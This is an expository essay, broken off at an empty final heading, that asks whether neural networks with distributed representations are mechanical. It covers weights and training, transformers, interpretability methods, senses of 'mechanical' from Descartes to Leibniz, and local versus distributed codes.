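# Are neural networks with distributed representations mechanical systems?

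## The question, and how a neural network stores what it learns

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units. Each unit holds a number and passes it on to other units through connections of varying strength. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets those strengths by adjusting them over many examples until the network gives good answers. Networks of this kind recognise faces, translate between languages and produce the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. What a network has learned is stored in its connection strengths, which are tables of numbers, and no single number can be read as a fact or a rule.

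People draw opposite conclusions from this. Some hold that a network is not a mechanical system. Others point out that the computer only does fixed arithmetic on the tables, and conclude that the network is entirely mechanical and so can only match patterns. The reasoning, premise by premise, is as follows.

Argument A:

- A1. A neural network spreads its knowledge over its weights (the strengths of its connections), and no part of it states a rule or a fact.
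- A2. A mechanical system works by identifiable parts or by stated rules.
- Therefore a neural network is not mechanical.

Argument B:

- B1. Every step in a neural network is fixed arithmetic.
- B2. Whatever works by fixed arithmetic is mechanical.
- B3. Mechanical systems only match patterns.
- Therefore a neural network only matches patterns.

Both arguments are reconstructions, because the reasoning usually appears in fragments. The people who come closest to it tend to hold only one premise or reach the conclusion on other grounds. B1 and B2 together imply that the network is mechanical, which Argument A denies, so the two arguments can't both be sound unless "mechanical" means something different in each. Under A2, a mechanical system can work by identifiable parts or by stated rules, and A1 rules out only the stated rules. A clock's wheels don't state anything either, but they are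 identifiable working parts. The conclusion of Argument A therefore follows only if spread-out knowledge leaves no identifiable working parts, and settling that requires examining trained networks.

A1 has the longest history. In the 1980s connectionism, a movement that models the mind with neural networks, challenged the classical view that the mind processes symbols. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, held that a network's behaviour comes from satisfying many soft numerical constraints at once, not from interpreting hard rules. The philosophers Terry Horgan and John Tienson proposed a theory of cognition with "representations without rules". Aizawa, in *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument*, sets out the objection they had to meet: the units follow rules, so if patterns of activity in the units have meanings, there seem to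 be rules at the level of the meanings too. One possible answer is the distinction that Downes (2009), in *TNP 5. Distributed Representation*, written in 1990, draws between describing a process by abstract rules and regulating it by them. None of these positions amounts to Argument A. Smolensky, for example, calls networks computational systems and likens explanations of them to those of the physical sciences.

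The contrast with ordinary software in A2 is familiar. In Mounk's interview *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, the writer Robert Wright says of traditional programs that "you understand the whole thing because you can read it". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, comes close to the conclusion itself in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), where he calls current AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". His reasons are that developers grow these systems more than they make them and cannot fully explain or predict the result. He does not appeal to where the systems store their knowledge. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published online by AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that AI models, like the weather, are complex systems that nobody can easily reduce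 to simple mechanisms. Their claim is about which explanations will succeed, and a system can be mechanical even if attempts to explain it fail.

Argument B is more common. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two of its slogans, "it's just doing matrix multiplication" and "it's just predicting the next token", as attempts to debunk talk of minds in language models. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) describes the second as a popular view among people who build AI models, and rejects it. Lisikh, in the newspaper column *The AI reasoning myth*, bluntly claims that there are no rules and no logic, only statistical guessing. Lisikh thus treats the absence of rules, stated in A1, as a reason to think less of the network.

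Premise B3 faces the strongest objections. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call the mistake behind it the "Redescription Fallacy", in which a critic describes a system in low-level terms and infers from that description alone that the system lacks some higher-level capacity. A piano is a set of hammers that strike strings, yet it produces harmony. The inference would hold if the critic could also show that no system of that low-level kind can have the capacity. Grzankowski and colleagues set a slightly different requirement. The arithmetic makes talk of reasoning or belief superfluous only if the two explanations compete and the arithmetical one is better. It is far from obvious that they compete, since few people think that an account of someone's neurons rules out an account of that person's reasons. Nor is the arithmetical explanation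 clearly better, because it fits any output and so predicts none in particular.

These replies do not address critics who reach a similar verdict without relying on B3. Emily Bender and colleagues, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote, argued in 2021 that a language model's text lacks communicative intent because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl* revisits a 2018 remark in which Pearl credited deep learning with impressive abilities "but no intelligence", arguing that it has no grasp of cause and effect.

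### Units, weights and training

A unit's *activation* is the value it takes while the network processes a particular input. A *weight* is a number, set by training, that fixes how strongly one unit affects another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, a unit commonly multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on that connection and adds up the products, then usually adjusts the total, for example by outputting zero unless the total reaches a threshold.

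A unit only multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into its own activation. For example, a unit that receives the activations 1, 0.5 and 0.2 through the weights 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5 has a total of 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. If it passes on positive totals and turns negative ones into zero, its activation is 0.6. If the second input rises from 0.5 to 2, the total drops to 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.1 = −0.3 and its activation is 0.

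Engineers arrange units in *layers*. The input layer takes its values from outside, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and the output layer gives the result. Between them are hidden layers, each of which computes its activations from the layer before. No one specifies what the hidden units represent. Smolensky observes that training supplies inputs and correct outputs, and the weights determine the values in between. He also writes that the weights have the same role as the program in a conventional computer.

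The usual way to set the weights is *gradient descent*. The training program runs the network on an input with a known answer and measures the error. It then works out, for each weight, how steeply the error would rise or fall if that weight grew a little, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Suppose the three-input unit should have given 1 instead of 0.6. The squared error is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The slope for each weight is 2 × (0.6 − 1) times the activation arriving through it, which gives −0.8, −0.4 and −0.16. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.88, −0.56 and 0.516. The unit's output on the same input then rises to about 0.70, and the squared error falls to about 0.09. In a network with hidden layers, an algorithm called backpropagation carries the error backwards from the outputs to calculate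 the slope for every weight.

The small example shows where A1 comes from. A single training case moved all three weights, and the next case will move the same three again, perhaps in the opposite direction, so no case has a weight to itself. A network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained in 1986 to produce the past tense of English verbs is a larger example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it learned 460 verbs in about 200 rounds of training and did fairly well on verbs outside the training set. During training it produced forms like "broked", mixing regular and irregular endings much as children do. Nobody had given it the rule "add -ed", and none of its weights contains that rule. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the network handled some new regular verbs badly, and took this as a sign that networks associate and match patterns but have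 fundamental trouble with general rules. Better performance could answer their objection, because it rests on particular errors, but could not answer Argument B, which starts from the arithmetic.

### What a language model computes

A language model is a network that learns to predict how a text continues. It works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner report that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Given "The cat is on the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, such as "mat". The weights start at random values, so the first predictions are no better than chance, but after billions of training steps the predictions are good enough to produce fluent prose. Developers then usually train the model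 further, for instance on human rankings of its answers, and after that the weights stay fixed. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, which may involve a random draw, then appends it to the text and runs the network again. Computing the probabilities involves only arithmetic, so B1 holds of that computation.

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions in the text. For every token, the network computes how relevant each earlier token is and mixes in information from the relevant ones. At the word "it", for example, attention can bring in information about the noun that "it" stands for. The network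 computes these relevance scores anew for each input, so they are activations, not weights, although weights determine how it computes them. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, using much wider layers of units similar to the three-input unit. Each part adds its result to the token's vector, which runs through the whole stack. After the last block, another set of weights turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the network converts these scores into probabilities.

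### Why training does not reveal the solution

Someone could know all of this about a model and still not know how it does any particular task. The training objective defines what counts as an error, but not how the network avoids it. To predict the token after "2 + 2 =", a network might have stored the answer or might add the numbers, and gradient descent reinforces both equally. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make this point in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* against the inference that models trained to predict words can only match superficial statistics.

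Experiments support them. Millière and Buckner note that networks can learn millions of examples that researchers have labelled at random. Random labels follow no principle, so the networks must memorise them. A low error on the training examples is therefore compatible with pure memorisation, but also with a solution that works on new examples. In grokking, a network spends a long time apparently memorising its examples, then abruptly begins to succeed on new ones. The solution changes although the training procedure stays the same, and Beckmann and Queloz add that the network usually becomes simpler inside as this happens.

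Reading the weights doesn't help either. A large model has roughly ten billion to a trillion weights, and its developers can print every one. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that they see vast matrices of numbers that perform cognitive tasks, but how the matrices do this "isn't obvious". Millière and Buckner (2024) add, in the second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, that even a complete mathematical description of a model, written as one enormous function, would not by itself explain what the model does in a specific case.

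### Four ways to look inside

Researchers who want to know what solution a network has learned therefore have to experiment on the trained network. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes its aim as explaining how networks work by uncovering their causal mechanisms. Most of the field's findings rest on four operations.

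A *probe* is a simple model that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to working out from the ripples on a pond which letters someone threw in. The right instruments might make this possible, but the pond would still not represent the word they spell.

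*Ablation* tests whether a network uses a particular part by removing that part, or setting it to zero, and observing what changes. For example, a researcher might switch off one unit in an image classifier and count how many more pictures the classifier mislabels. Early connectionist researchers disabled units at random and found that performance declined gradually. The results are harder to interpret when one unit serves several purposes at once (superposition), because disabling it also affects functions the researcher didn't mean to test.

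*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one recorded from a different input. A researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" but replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, the answer depends on information that component carries. Researchers can repeat this for each component to map the parts that matter for a task.

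*Steering* means pushing a chosen pattern of activation up or down while the network runs. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it, and they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum. Beckmann and Queloz recount that the model, when asked about its physical form, answered that it was the bridge. The result shows that the pattern affects the output, but such a large push also puts the network into a state it would be unlikely to reach on its own. For this reason, Millière and Buckner ask that the effects of an intervention fit the hypothesis being tested and not come merely from activations unlike any in training.

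## Different meanings of "mechanical"

People call engines, long division and lifeless recitals "mechanical", and they mean something different each time. Five senses matter for Arguments A and B:

- *Causal*: physical causes alone govern everything the system does.
- *Procedural*: the system carries out an effective procedure, a finite set of exact instructions that someone could follow step by step without insight.
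- *Structural*: the system consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for what it does.
- *Rote*: the system responds in a fixed, inflexible way and without understanding.
- *Engineered*: a maker designed the system and assembled it from parts.

Alan Turing's 1936 analysis of what a human clerk can calculate by following rules gave the procedural sense its exact form. The structural sense follows recent philosophy of science. The causal and rote senses are older than the other two.

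### Mechanism in the seventeenth century

The causal sense comes from a dispute about physics. Followers of Aristotle explained what a body does by its "substantial form", an inner nature that makes it the kind of thing it is. The mechanists thought such explanations were empty. Falkenstein, in *Early Modern Philosophy*, quotes Leibniz, who compared them to saying that watches told the time by "some faculty of clockness" and needed no wheels.

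Descartes, in *Principles of Philosophy*, tried to explain all of nature by the sizes, shapes and motions of particles and by what must happen when they collide. He saw no difference between artefacts and natural bodies, except that the working parts of artefacts are mostly large enough to see. He thought it just as natural for a clock with certain wheels to tell the time as for a tree from a certain seed to bear apples. In 1674, Boyle defended a similar programme in *The Grounds for and Excellence of the Corpuscular or Mechanical Philosophy*, using two principles, matter and motion. Critics thought two principles could cover only a few branches of science. Boyle replied that they might as well claim that the alphabet can supply the words for one book but not for a whole library.

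The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) associates the movement with the view that all change comes from bodies moving and touching. Physicists soon dropped the requirement of contact. Newton's gravity acts between bodies that do not touch, but it is still a physical cause. The causal sense in use today is therefore wider than Boyle's and includes any cause that physicists recognise.

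This meaning also sets a very low bar, because a system only has to obey the laws of nature. Descartes remarks that a badly made clock that tells the wrong time obeys them just as closely as a good one. *God's Machines* (Wheeler, 2008) therefore identifies two richer notions of a machine in Descartes. The first is a physical system that can work correctly or incorrectly, and the second is a system of this kind that is made of special-purpose parts. Descartes thought the human body was a machine in all these ways, with God as its designer. He also allowed that this machine could learn from experience. In his physiology, a fine vapour flows through tubes in the brain and sometimes reshapes the brain around them, so that the same stimulus later has a different effect.

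### How the word became an insult

Descartes meant the comparison as praise. Wheeler points out that clocks were rare and expensive in Descartes's day, and that rich people bought animal-like automata to impress their guests. But the contrast behind the insult is already in Descartes's *Discourse on the Method* of 1637, which proposes two tests for telling a machine in human form from a human being. A machine might utter words when someone touches it in a particular spot, but it could not arrange words to answer whatever anyone says to it, as even the dullest person can. It might also do some things better than people, but it would fail at others, which would reveal that it did not act from understanding. Excellence at one task proves little. A passage in *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* gives the example of a clock, which measures time more exactly than people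 can with all their wisdom.

By 1949 the admiration had faded. First Things' *Descartes's myth* quotes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who called the idea that human nature differs from clockwork only in complexity a "discouraging rider" to mechanics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people still use "mechanism" to praise the best science, but also to deride a narrow and lifeless view of the world.

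Descartes did give an argument that machines are inflexible. He wrote that reason is a universal instrument, whereas a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each particular action, and that no machine could in practice have enough organs for every situation in life. The weak premise is that each action needs its own arrangement. A pocket calculator uses the same few circuits for every multiplication, including those nobody has done before. Language models now reply appropriately to almost anything people say to them, without a separate part for each reply, so they do what Descartes thought no machine could do.

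Critics still use his other test, uneven performance. When a model fails a task, they infer that it never had the ability it seemed to show elsewhere. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures can be evidence, but only when no other explanation is as good. For example, language models became known for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters, so the mistake seems to come from how the word is encoded rather than from an inability to count.

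### Leibniz's mill

In section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz argues that shapes and motions cannot explain perception. He imagines a machine that can think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. In Strickland's translation, the visitor would see "only parts pushing one another", and never anything to explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to something simple, without parts.

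Scholars dispute how the conclusion follows. Lodge (2014) surveys three interpretations and adds a fourth. Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, finds two arguments in texts Leibniz wrote between 1702 and 1704. One relies on Leibniz's definition of perception as the representation of many things in something simple. A mill is not simple, so by this definition it cannot perceive. The argument is valid, but a materialist has no reason to accept the definition.

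Leibniz's other argument is that matter does not naturally think, because nobody can conceive how shapes and motions would combine to produce thought, and God would not put anything absolutely inexplicable into the natural order. This version might persuade someone who rejects Leibniz's definition, but it requires a reliable way to tell what is inexplicable from what nobody has explained yet, and Leibniz did not have one. Duncan points out that Leibniz had just used the same reasoning against Newton, arguing that matter has no power to attract distant matter because nobody could conceive a mechanical explanation of how it would. Leibniz was wrong about gravity, but Duncan concedes that he could still be right about the mind, since adding forces to the mill may not make perception any easier to explain.

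The visit to the mill establishes little, because a visitor inside an enlarged pocket calculator would see switches opening and closing but never a sum. Yet the calculator adds, and a visitor who traced the connections between the switches could explain how. Conscious experience may differ from addition in this respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* notes that the mill argument resembles contemporary arguments that some materialist theories cannot explain consciousness, and those arguments remain unsettled.

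Leibniz's mill argument doesn't support Argument B, because Leibniz put no limit on what a machine can do. In a 1702 letter to the philosopher Pierre Bayle, which Duncan quotes, he allowed that a machine "could produce the most wonderful things in the world" and denied only that it could perceive them.

### Six cases

The table shows how the five senses apply to six cases, including a lookup table, which stores a separate answer for every possible input.

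| Case | Causal | Procedural | Structural | Rote | Engineered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Yes | Doubtful: it counts, but follows no instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clerk following written rules | Yes, unless minds are immaterial | Yes | Yes | The task is; the clerk is not | The rules are; the clerk is not |
| Lookup table in a computer | Yes | Yes: find the entry, copy the answer | Yes: a store and a search device | Yes | Usually |
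| Hurricane | Yes | No | Yes, though the parts have vague boundaries | No: it has no task to perform | No |
| Living cell | Yes | In part at most | Yes | No: it adapts to conditions | No |
| Trained network | Yes | Yes | Units and layers: yes. Parts that match what it learned: open | Open | Layout and training program: yes. Weights: no |

A hurricane has interacting parts, although they serve no purpose. Water evaporates from a warm sea, rises and condenses, and the heat this releases draws in more moist air. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the greenhouse effect as a mechanism of the same kind. A forecaster's computer carries out a procedure to predict the storm, but the storm itself does not carry one out. A cell comes closest to carrying out a procedure when it builds proteins, because it translates the genetic code three letters at a time by a nearly fixed scheme. The clerk's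 rules require no insight, but the clerk may still understand what they are for.

Few of the senses entail one another. A system can be causal without being mechanical in any other sense. A falling stone, for example, obeys physical causes, but no organisation among its parts explains the fall. Anything made of matter that is procedural, structural or engineered is also causal, at least if physical causes alone govern matter. An exception would need something immaterial, such as a clerk whose soul follows the rules. An engineered system is also structural if it works because of how its maker arranged the parts, but a structural system need not be engineered, as the cell shows.

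The most important distinction here is between procedural and rote. The steps of an effective procedure need no insight, but its results need not be limited in the same way. A clerk who knows the multiplication table up to nine times nine and how to carry digits can multiply any two whole numbers, given enough paper, even though almost none of the answers appear in the clerk's instructions. The clerk does each step by rote, but the procedure as a whole works for endlessly many new cases.

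These distinctions also resolve the apparent contradiction between Arguments A and B. Argument A is about "identifiable parts or stated rules", which covers the structural sense and a narrow version of the procedural one. B1 and B2 are about fixed arithmetic. A network could carry out fixed arithmetic without having separate working parts for what it has learned, so it could be mechanical in B's sense but not in A's.

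### Where Argument B changes the meaning

B1 and B2 are true in the procedural sense of "mechanical", because fixed arithmetic is an effective procedure. They are also true in the causal sense, at least of the computer that does the arithmetic. But B3, the premise that mechanical systems only match patterns, sounds right because of the rote sense, in which a mechanical system is inflexible and understands nothing. Such a system presumably does little more than pair inputs with stock responses.

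The argument is valid only if the word keeps one meaning throughout, and then a premise fails or needs a defence of its own:

- In the procedural sense, B3 claims that whatever carries out an effective procedure only matches patterns. The clerk's multiplication is a counterexample, unless "pattern matching" covers all calculation, in which case the conclusion takes nothing away from the network.
- In the causal sense, B3 applies to human brains as well if minds are physical, and would show that people only match patterns.
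- In the rote sense, B3 is plausible, but B2 now claims that whatever works by fixed arithmetic is inflexible and understands nothing, which is what the critic set out to prove.

A recent argument comes close to this pattern with more care. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, starts from the fact that a language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum length of context. For each possible context *x* it gives a probability distribution over the next token, written κ(· | *x*). Mathematicians call such a mapping a Markov kernel, and a process that runs on one has no memory beyond its current state. Højer describes what would count as consistency in these terms. If two contexts *x* and *x′* differ only in ways that logic ignores, the model's predictions should hardly differ:

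distance between κ(· | *x*) and κ(· | *x′*) ≤ ε

And if *y* follows from *x* by a rule of logic, the model should almost always continue *x* with *y*:

κ(*y* | *x*) ≥ 1 − δ

A perfectly logical model would have ε and δ equal to zero. Next-token training does not directly minimize either, and in experiments some models have changed their answers when a question was altered in irrelevant ways. Højer concludes that language models are "statistical pattern matchers" and not genuine reasoners.

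The kernel alone doesn't support that conclusion. A program that adds numbers by carrying digits, and prints the result one digit at a time, is also a Markov kernel if its inputs have a maximum length, with the correct next digit always given a probability of 1. A program that looks up every sum in a table has the same kernel. The kernel specifies which outputs follow which inputs, but the dispute is about how the system gets from one to the other. The point about training and the observed failures are better evidence, and give good reason to doubt that models are logically reliable. But Højer adds that scores on these measures would show only how stable the kernel is. On that view, even a perfect score wouldn't establish that a model reasons, so an imperfect score can't be the main reason for denying that it does.

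### "It is only matrix multiplication"

The slogan that a neural network is just matrix multiplication is slightly false. Multiplying a list of activations by a matrix, a table of weights, computes the weighted totals for a whole layer at once. If a network did nothing else, extra layers would add nothing, because multiplying by one matrix and then another has the same effect as multiplying once by their product, just as doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six. Networks avoid this by changing the totals between multiplications, for example by replacing negative totals with zero. Suppose one unit that does this receives *x* and another receives −*x*. When *x* = 3 they output 3 and 0, and when *x* = −3 they output 0 and 3. The sum of their outputs is the absolute value of *x*, which matrix multiplication alone cannot compute.

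With these steps included, the description is true, but it leaves many questions unanswered. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for analysing an information-processing machine. The computational level concerns the problem it solves and why its strategy suits that problem, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns how a physical system realises them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) places matrix multiplication and the hardware that performs it at the implementation level.

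The slogan therefore applies both to a network that has memorised its sums and to one that has learned to add. The weights and layout determine which of the two a network is, because networks with the same weights and layout run the same algorithm. If a network has learned to add, its arithmetic operations are all that the addition requires. The slogan doesn't describe how the particular multiplications fit together, so it isn't evidence for or against the view that the network reasons.

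We also can't tell how a system works from its answers alone. Descartes observed that a craftsman could make two equally reliable clocks that look alike from the outside but have completely different mechanisms inside. To find out which mechanism a clock has, someone has to open it and see how the wheels connect.

### "Grown, not built"

Neural networks are only partly mechanical in the engineered sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown", and Clark's remark about a mysterious creature rests on a similar idea. This is mostly correct, because no one designed how a language model should resolve a pronoun or add two numbers. But people do choose the number of layers, the training examples and the measure of error, and they write the program that adjusts the weights.

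The other four senses of "mechanical" do not depend on whether a network was grown through training or assembled. Growth has physical causes, just as assembly does, a point Descartes made with the example of an apple tree. The finished network carries out fixed arithmetic however its weights were produced. Whether it is inflexible depends on how it responds to new inputs, and gradual training could produce either a flexible or an inflexible network.

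A network can have organised parts even if it was grown rather than assembled. Cells have organised parts, and nobody assembled the first cell. The idea that growth rules out such parts may come from an older picture of mechanisms. Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* says people used to think of a mechanism as a machine like a pocket watch, in which each part has a clear location and a job that someone designed it to do. Recent philosophers of science don't require a designer or a purpose, and they allow parts with less definite boundaries.

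Knowing where something came from also does little to explain how it works. Boyle imagined someone who asks how a watch strikes the hours and is told that watchmaker Smith made it to do so. The answer may be true, but it doesn't explain how the watch strikes. Similarly, saying that gradient descent produced a network, or that the network grew, doesn't explain how it adds.

The lack of a blueprint does make the answer harder to find. Descartes wrote that people with experience of machinery can look at some parts of a machine whose function they know and easily guess the design of the parts they can't see. This works because makers tend to solve similar problems in similar ways. But no maker chose a trained network's solution, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people. A researcher's first guess about the hidden parts may well be wrong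 as a result.

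## What makes a representation distributed

Argument A works only if spreading knowledge across a network leaves no identifiable working parts. But "distributed" can refer to several different arrangements, and some of them do leave identifiable parts. The differences are easiest to see in activations, although items can share weights in similar ways.

### Spread over many units

The simplest way to represent things in a network is to give each thing its own unit, for example one unit for chimpanzees and another for onions. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. They define a distributed representation as one in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps to represent many things.

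One advantage of distributed representations is that learning carries over to similar cases. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the weights on connections from all the units that are active for chimpanzees. Many of these units are also active for gorillas, so the network now treats gorillas as more likely to enjoy onions too. If it later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the weight changes for the units shared by all apes cancel out, and the units that distinguish chimpanzees from other apes remain associated with liking onions. If each animal had its own single unit, learning about chimpanzees would not change the gorilla unit's connections.

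Another advantage is accuracy. Suppose each unit responds whenever a dot falls within its circular zone, and the zones overlap. As the dot moves, the set of active units changes each time it crosses the edge of a zone. Larger zones put more edges in the dot's path, so the units together locate it more precisely, even though each unit alone is less precise. With *n* units and zones of radius *r* in a space of *k* dimensions, accuracy grows in proportion to *n* × *r*^(*k*−1), so doubling the radius in six dimensions makes the code 32 times as accurate. This only works if there are few dots, because when many crowd together, each zone contains several and different arrangements produce the same activity.

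Hinton and colleagues expected networks with distributed representations to have separate modules for very different things, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. Their representations are "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". A network built this way has identifiable parts even if nobody can divide up the patterns within a module.

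### Many items on the same resources

The philosopher Tim van Gelder thought that spreading an item over many units was too weak a criterion. The textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations* (LibreTexts) recounts his 1991 analysis. A representation that uses many units for one item is merely *extended*. A hundred units that respond only to red would form an extended representation. The network could lose a few of them without much harm, but they would still be a separate part for red. Some psychologists hold that mental images are extended over an area of the brain in this way, but don't usually call them distributed.

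Van Gelder's own criterion was *superposition*, in which the same resources represent several items. His dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), gives a strong version, where a single state of the system represents many contents at once. Superposition comes in degrees, because items can share all or only some of their resources.

LibreTexts objects that this criterion doesn't separate neural networks from older symbolic models. Many symbolic models describe a concept by a list of features, and a feature such as having fur appears in the lists for both cats and dogs. Van Gelder himself later acknowledged, in his encyclopedia entry *Distributed vs. local representation*, that it may be misguided to define distribution by how items correspond to resources. *Local versus distributed* (2005), a short commentary on the same dispute, calls the two terms a poor description of how neurons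 code information.

Cats and dogs share the fur feature because both have fur. A unit that responded to both cats and tax law would also help represent two items, but nothing about the items would explain the sharing. The problem seems to be that van Gelder's criterion covers both kinds of sharing, even though they have nearly opposite effects on how easily anyone can separate a representation into its parts.

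### Four codes for coloured shapes

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes composition from superposition. *Composition* represents an object by combining its features, such as green and square. *Superposition*, in Olah's narrower sense, represents more items than there are units by letting their patterns overlap. Olah illustrates the difference with four codes that Simon Thorpe proposed in 1989 for sixteen objects, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes. Each unit is either on or off. A unit in the next layer can only compare a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, and the codes differ in what a single such unit can detect.

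Thorpe's *local* code has sixteen units, one for each coloured shape. A later unit can respond to any set of these shapes if it gives their units positive weights and the others zero. For instance, it can respond to black circles and white triangles without responding to black triangles or white circles. The code can also represent several objects at once without confusion. Olah warns that a probe for red would work perfectly here, by adding up the four red units, although the code has no feature for red as such.

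The *semi-local* code has eight units, four for colours and four for shapes, and represents a red square by composition, activating the red unit and the square unit together. A later unit can detect everything red with one weight, or only red squares with two weights and a threshold that neither input reaches alone. A unit that has learned to respond to red also responds to red shapes that never appeared in training.

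But no single unit can now pick out just the black circles and white triangles. If the weights from the four relevant units are *b* (black), *w* (white), *c* (circle) and *t* (triangle), the two wanted objects give the totals *b* + *c* and *w* + *t*, and the two unwanted ones give *b* + *t* and *w* + *c*. Both pairs add up to *b* + *w* + *c* + *t*, so if both wanted totals are above the threshold, the unwanted ones can't both be below it. Showing two objects at once creates another problem, because a red square with a blue circle turns on the same four units as a red circle with a blue square. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem. A further layer with units for particular combinations can solve both problems, but this requires more units.

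Thorpe's *highly distributed* code needs only four units, because four on-off units have 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns, one for each object. A later unit can still pick out any single object, with positive weights from the units that should be on and negative weights from the rest. It generally can't pick out a colour. Suppose the code assigns patterns as follows:

| Object | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
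|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | off | off | off | off |
| Red square | on | on | on | on |
| Blue circle | on | on | off | off |
| Blue square | off | off | on | on |

The two red patterns together turn each unit on once, and so do the two blue ones. Whatever the weights, the weighted sums for the two red patterns therefore add up to the same amount as those for the two blue patterns, so no threshold can have both red sums above it and both blue sums below. The code also fails when two objects appear at once. A blue circle and a blue square together turn on all four units, which is the pattern for a red square.

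The *semi-distributed* code mixes the two strategies. Colours share some units and shapes share others. In Olah's example, green turns on units A and B, and square turns on D and E. Neither A nor B on its own means green, but a later unit that adds them together can detect green in any shape. That unit can make mistakes if several colours appear at once. If red used B and C, and blue used A and C, then red and blue together would turn on both A and B, and the later unit would detect a green that wasn't there.

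### Why composition and superposition compete

Thorpe's semi-local and highly distributed codes save units in different ways, although their names suggest a single scale from local to distributed. Both draw on the same limited supply of patterns. Four on-off units have sixteen patterns. Four features that can occur in any combination need all sixteen, which leaves none for a fifth feature. If the items never occur together, each pattern can stand for a different item, so the same units can represent sixteen items. In general, *m* on-off units can represent *m* freely combining features or up to 2^*m* items that occur one at a time.

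Olah points out a trade-off between two advantages that enthusiasts sometimes credit to distributed representations. Composition lets a network apply what it has learned to new cases, and superposition lets it store more items than it has units, but a code gains one at the expense of the other. A compromise is possible if most combinations of features are rare. For example, objects are hardly ever green, furry, French and radioactive, so a network can use the patterns for such combinations to store something else.

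### A local code in rotated coordinates

A third sense of "distributed", which Olah mentions but sets aside as trivial, matters for Argument A because it can make a network with perfectly separate features look thoroughly mixed.

The activations of two units, which can be positive or negative, give a point on a plane, and a feature can correspond to a direction in that plane. Suppose red is the direction (0.71, 0.71) and square is the direction (−0.71, 0.71), at right angles to it. A red object that isn't square has activations of 0.71 and 0.71, and a red square has activations of 0 and 1.41. Both units help represent both features, so the code is distributed by Hinton and colleagues' definition. Yet a later unit with weights of 0.71 and 0.71 receives a total input of 1 when the object is red and 0 when it isn't, whatever its shape. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one axis corresponds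 to red and the other to square, and the code is local.

In lecture slides from the University of Toronto, Hinton compares calling a representation distributed with calling an object "moving". A representation is distributed relative to a choice of units, just as an object moves relative to something else. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that every unit can therefore take part in representing every input without superposition, as long as the features are at right angles. They use "superposition" to mean having more features than dimensions, where a *dimension* is one independent number in the activations.

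The natural axes depend on the layer. In the vectors that stand for words, nothing favours the original axes, because all the vectors could be rotated, and the reverse rotation applied to the weights that multiply them, without changing the model's output. A layer that turns negative totals into zero does so for each unit separately. This gives some reason to expect features to line up with units, though Elhage and colleagues found that they often do not.

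### Five features in two dimensions

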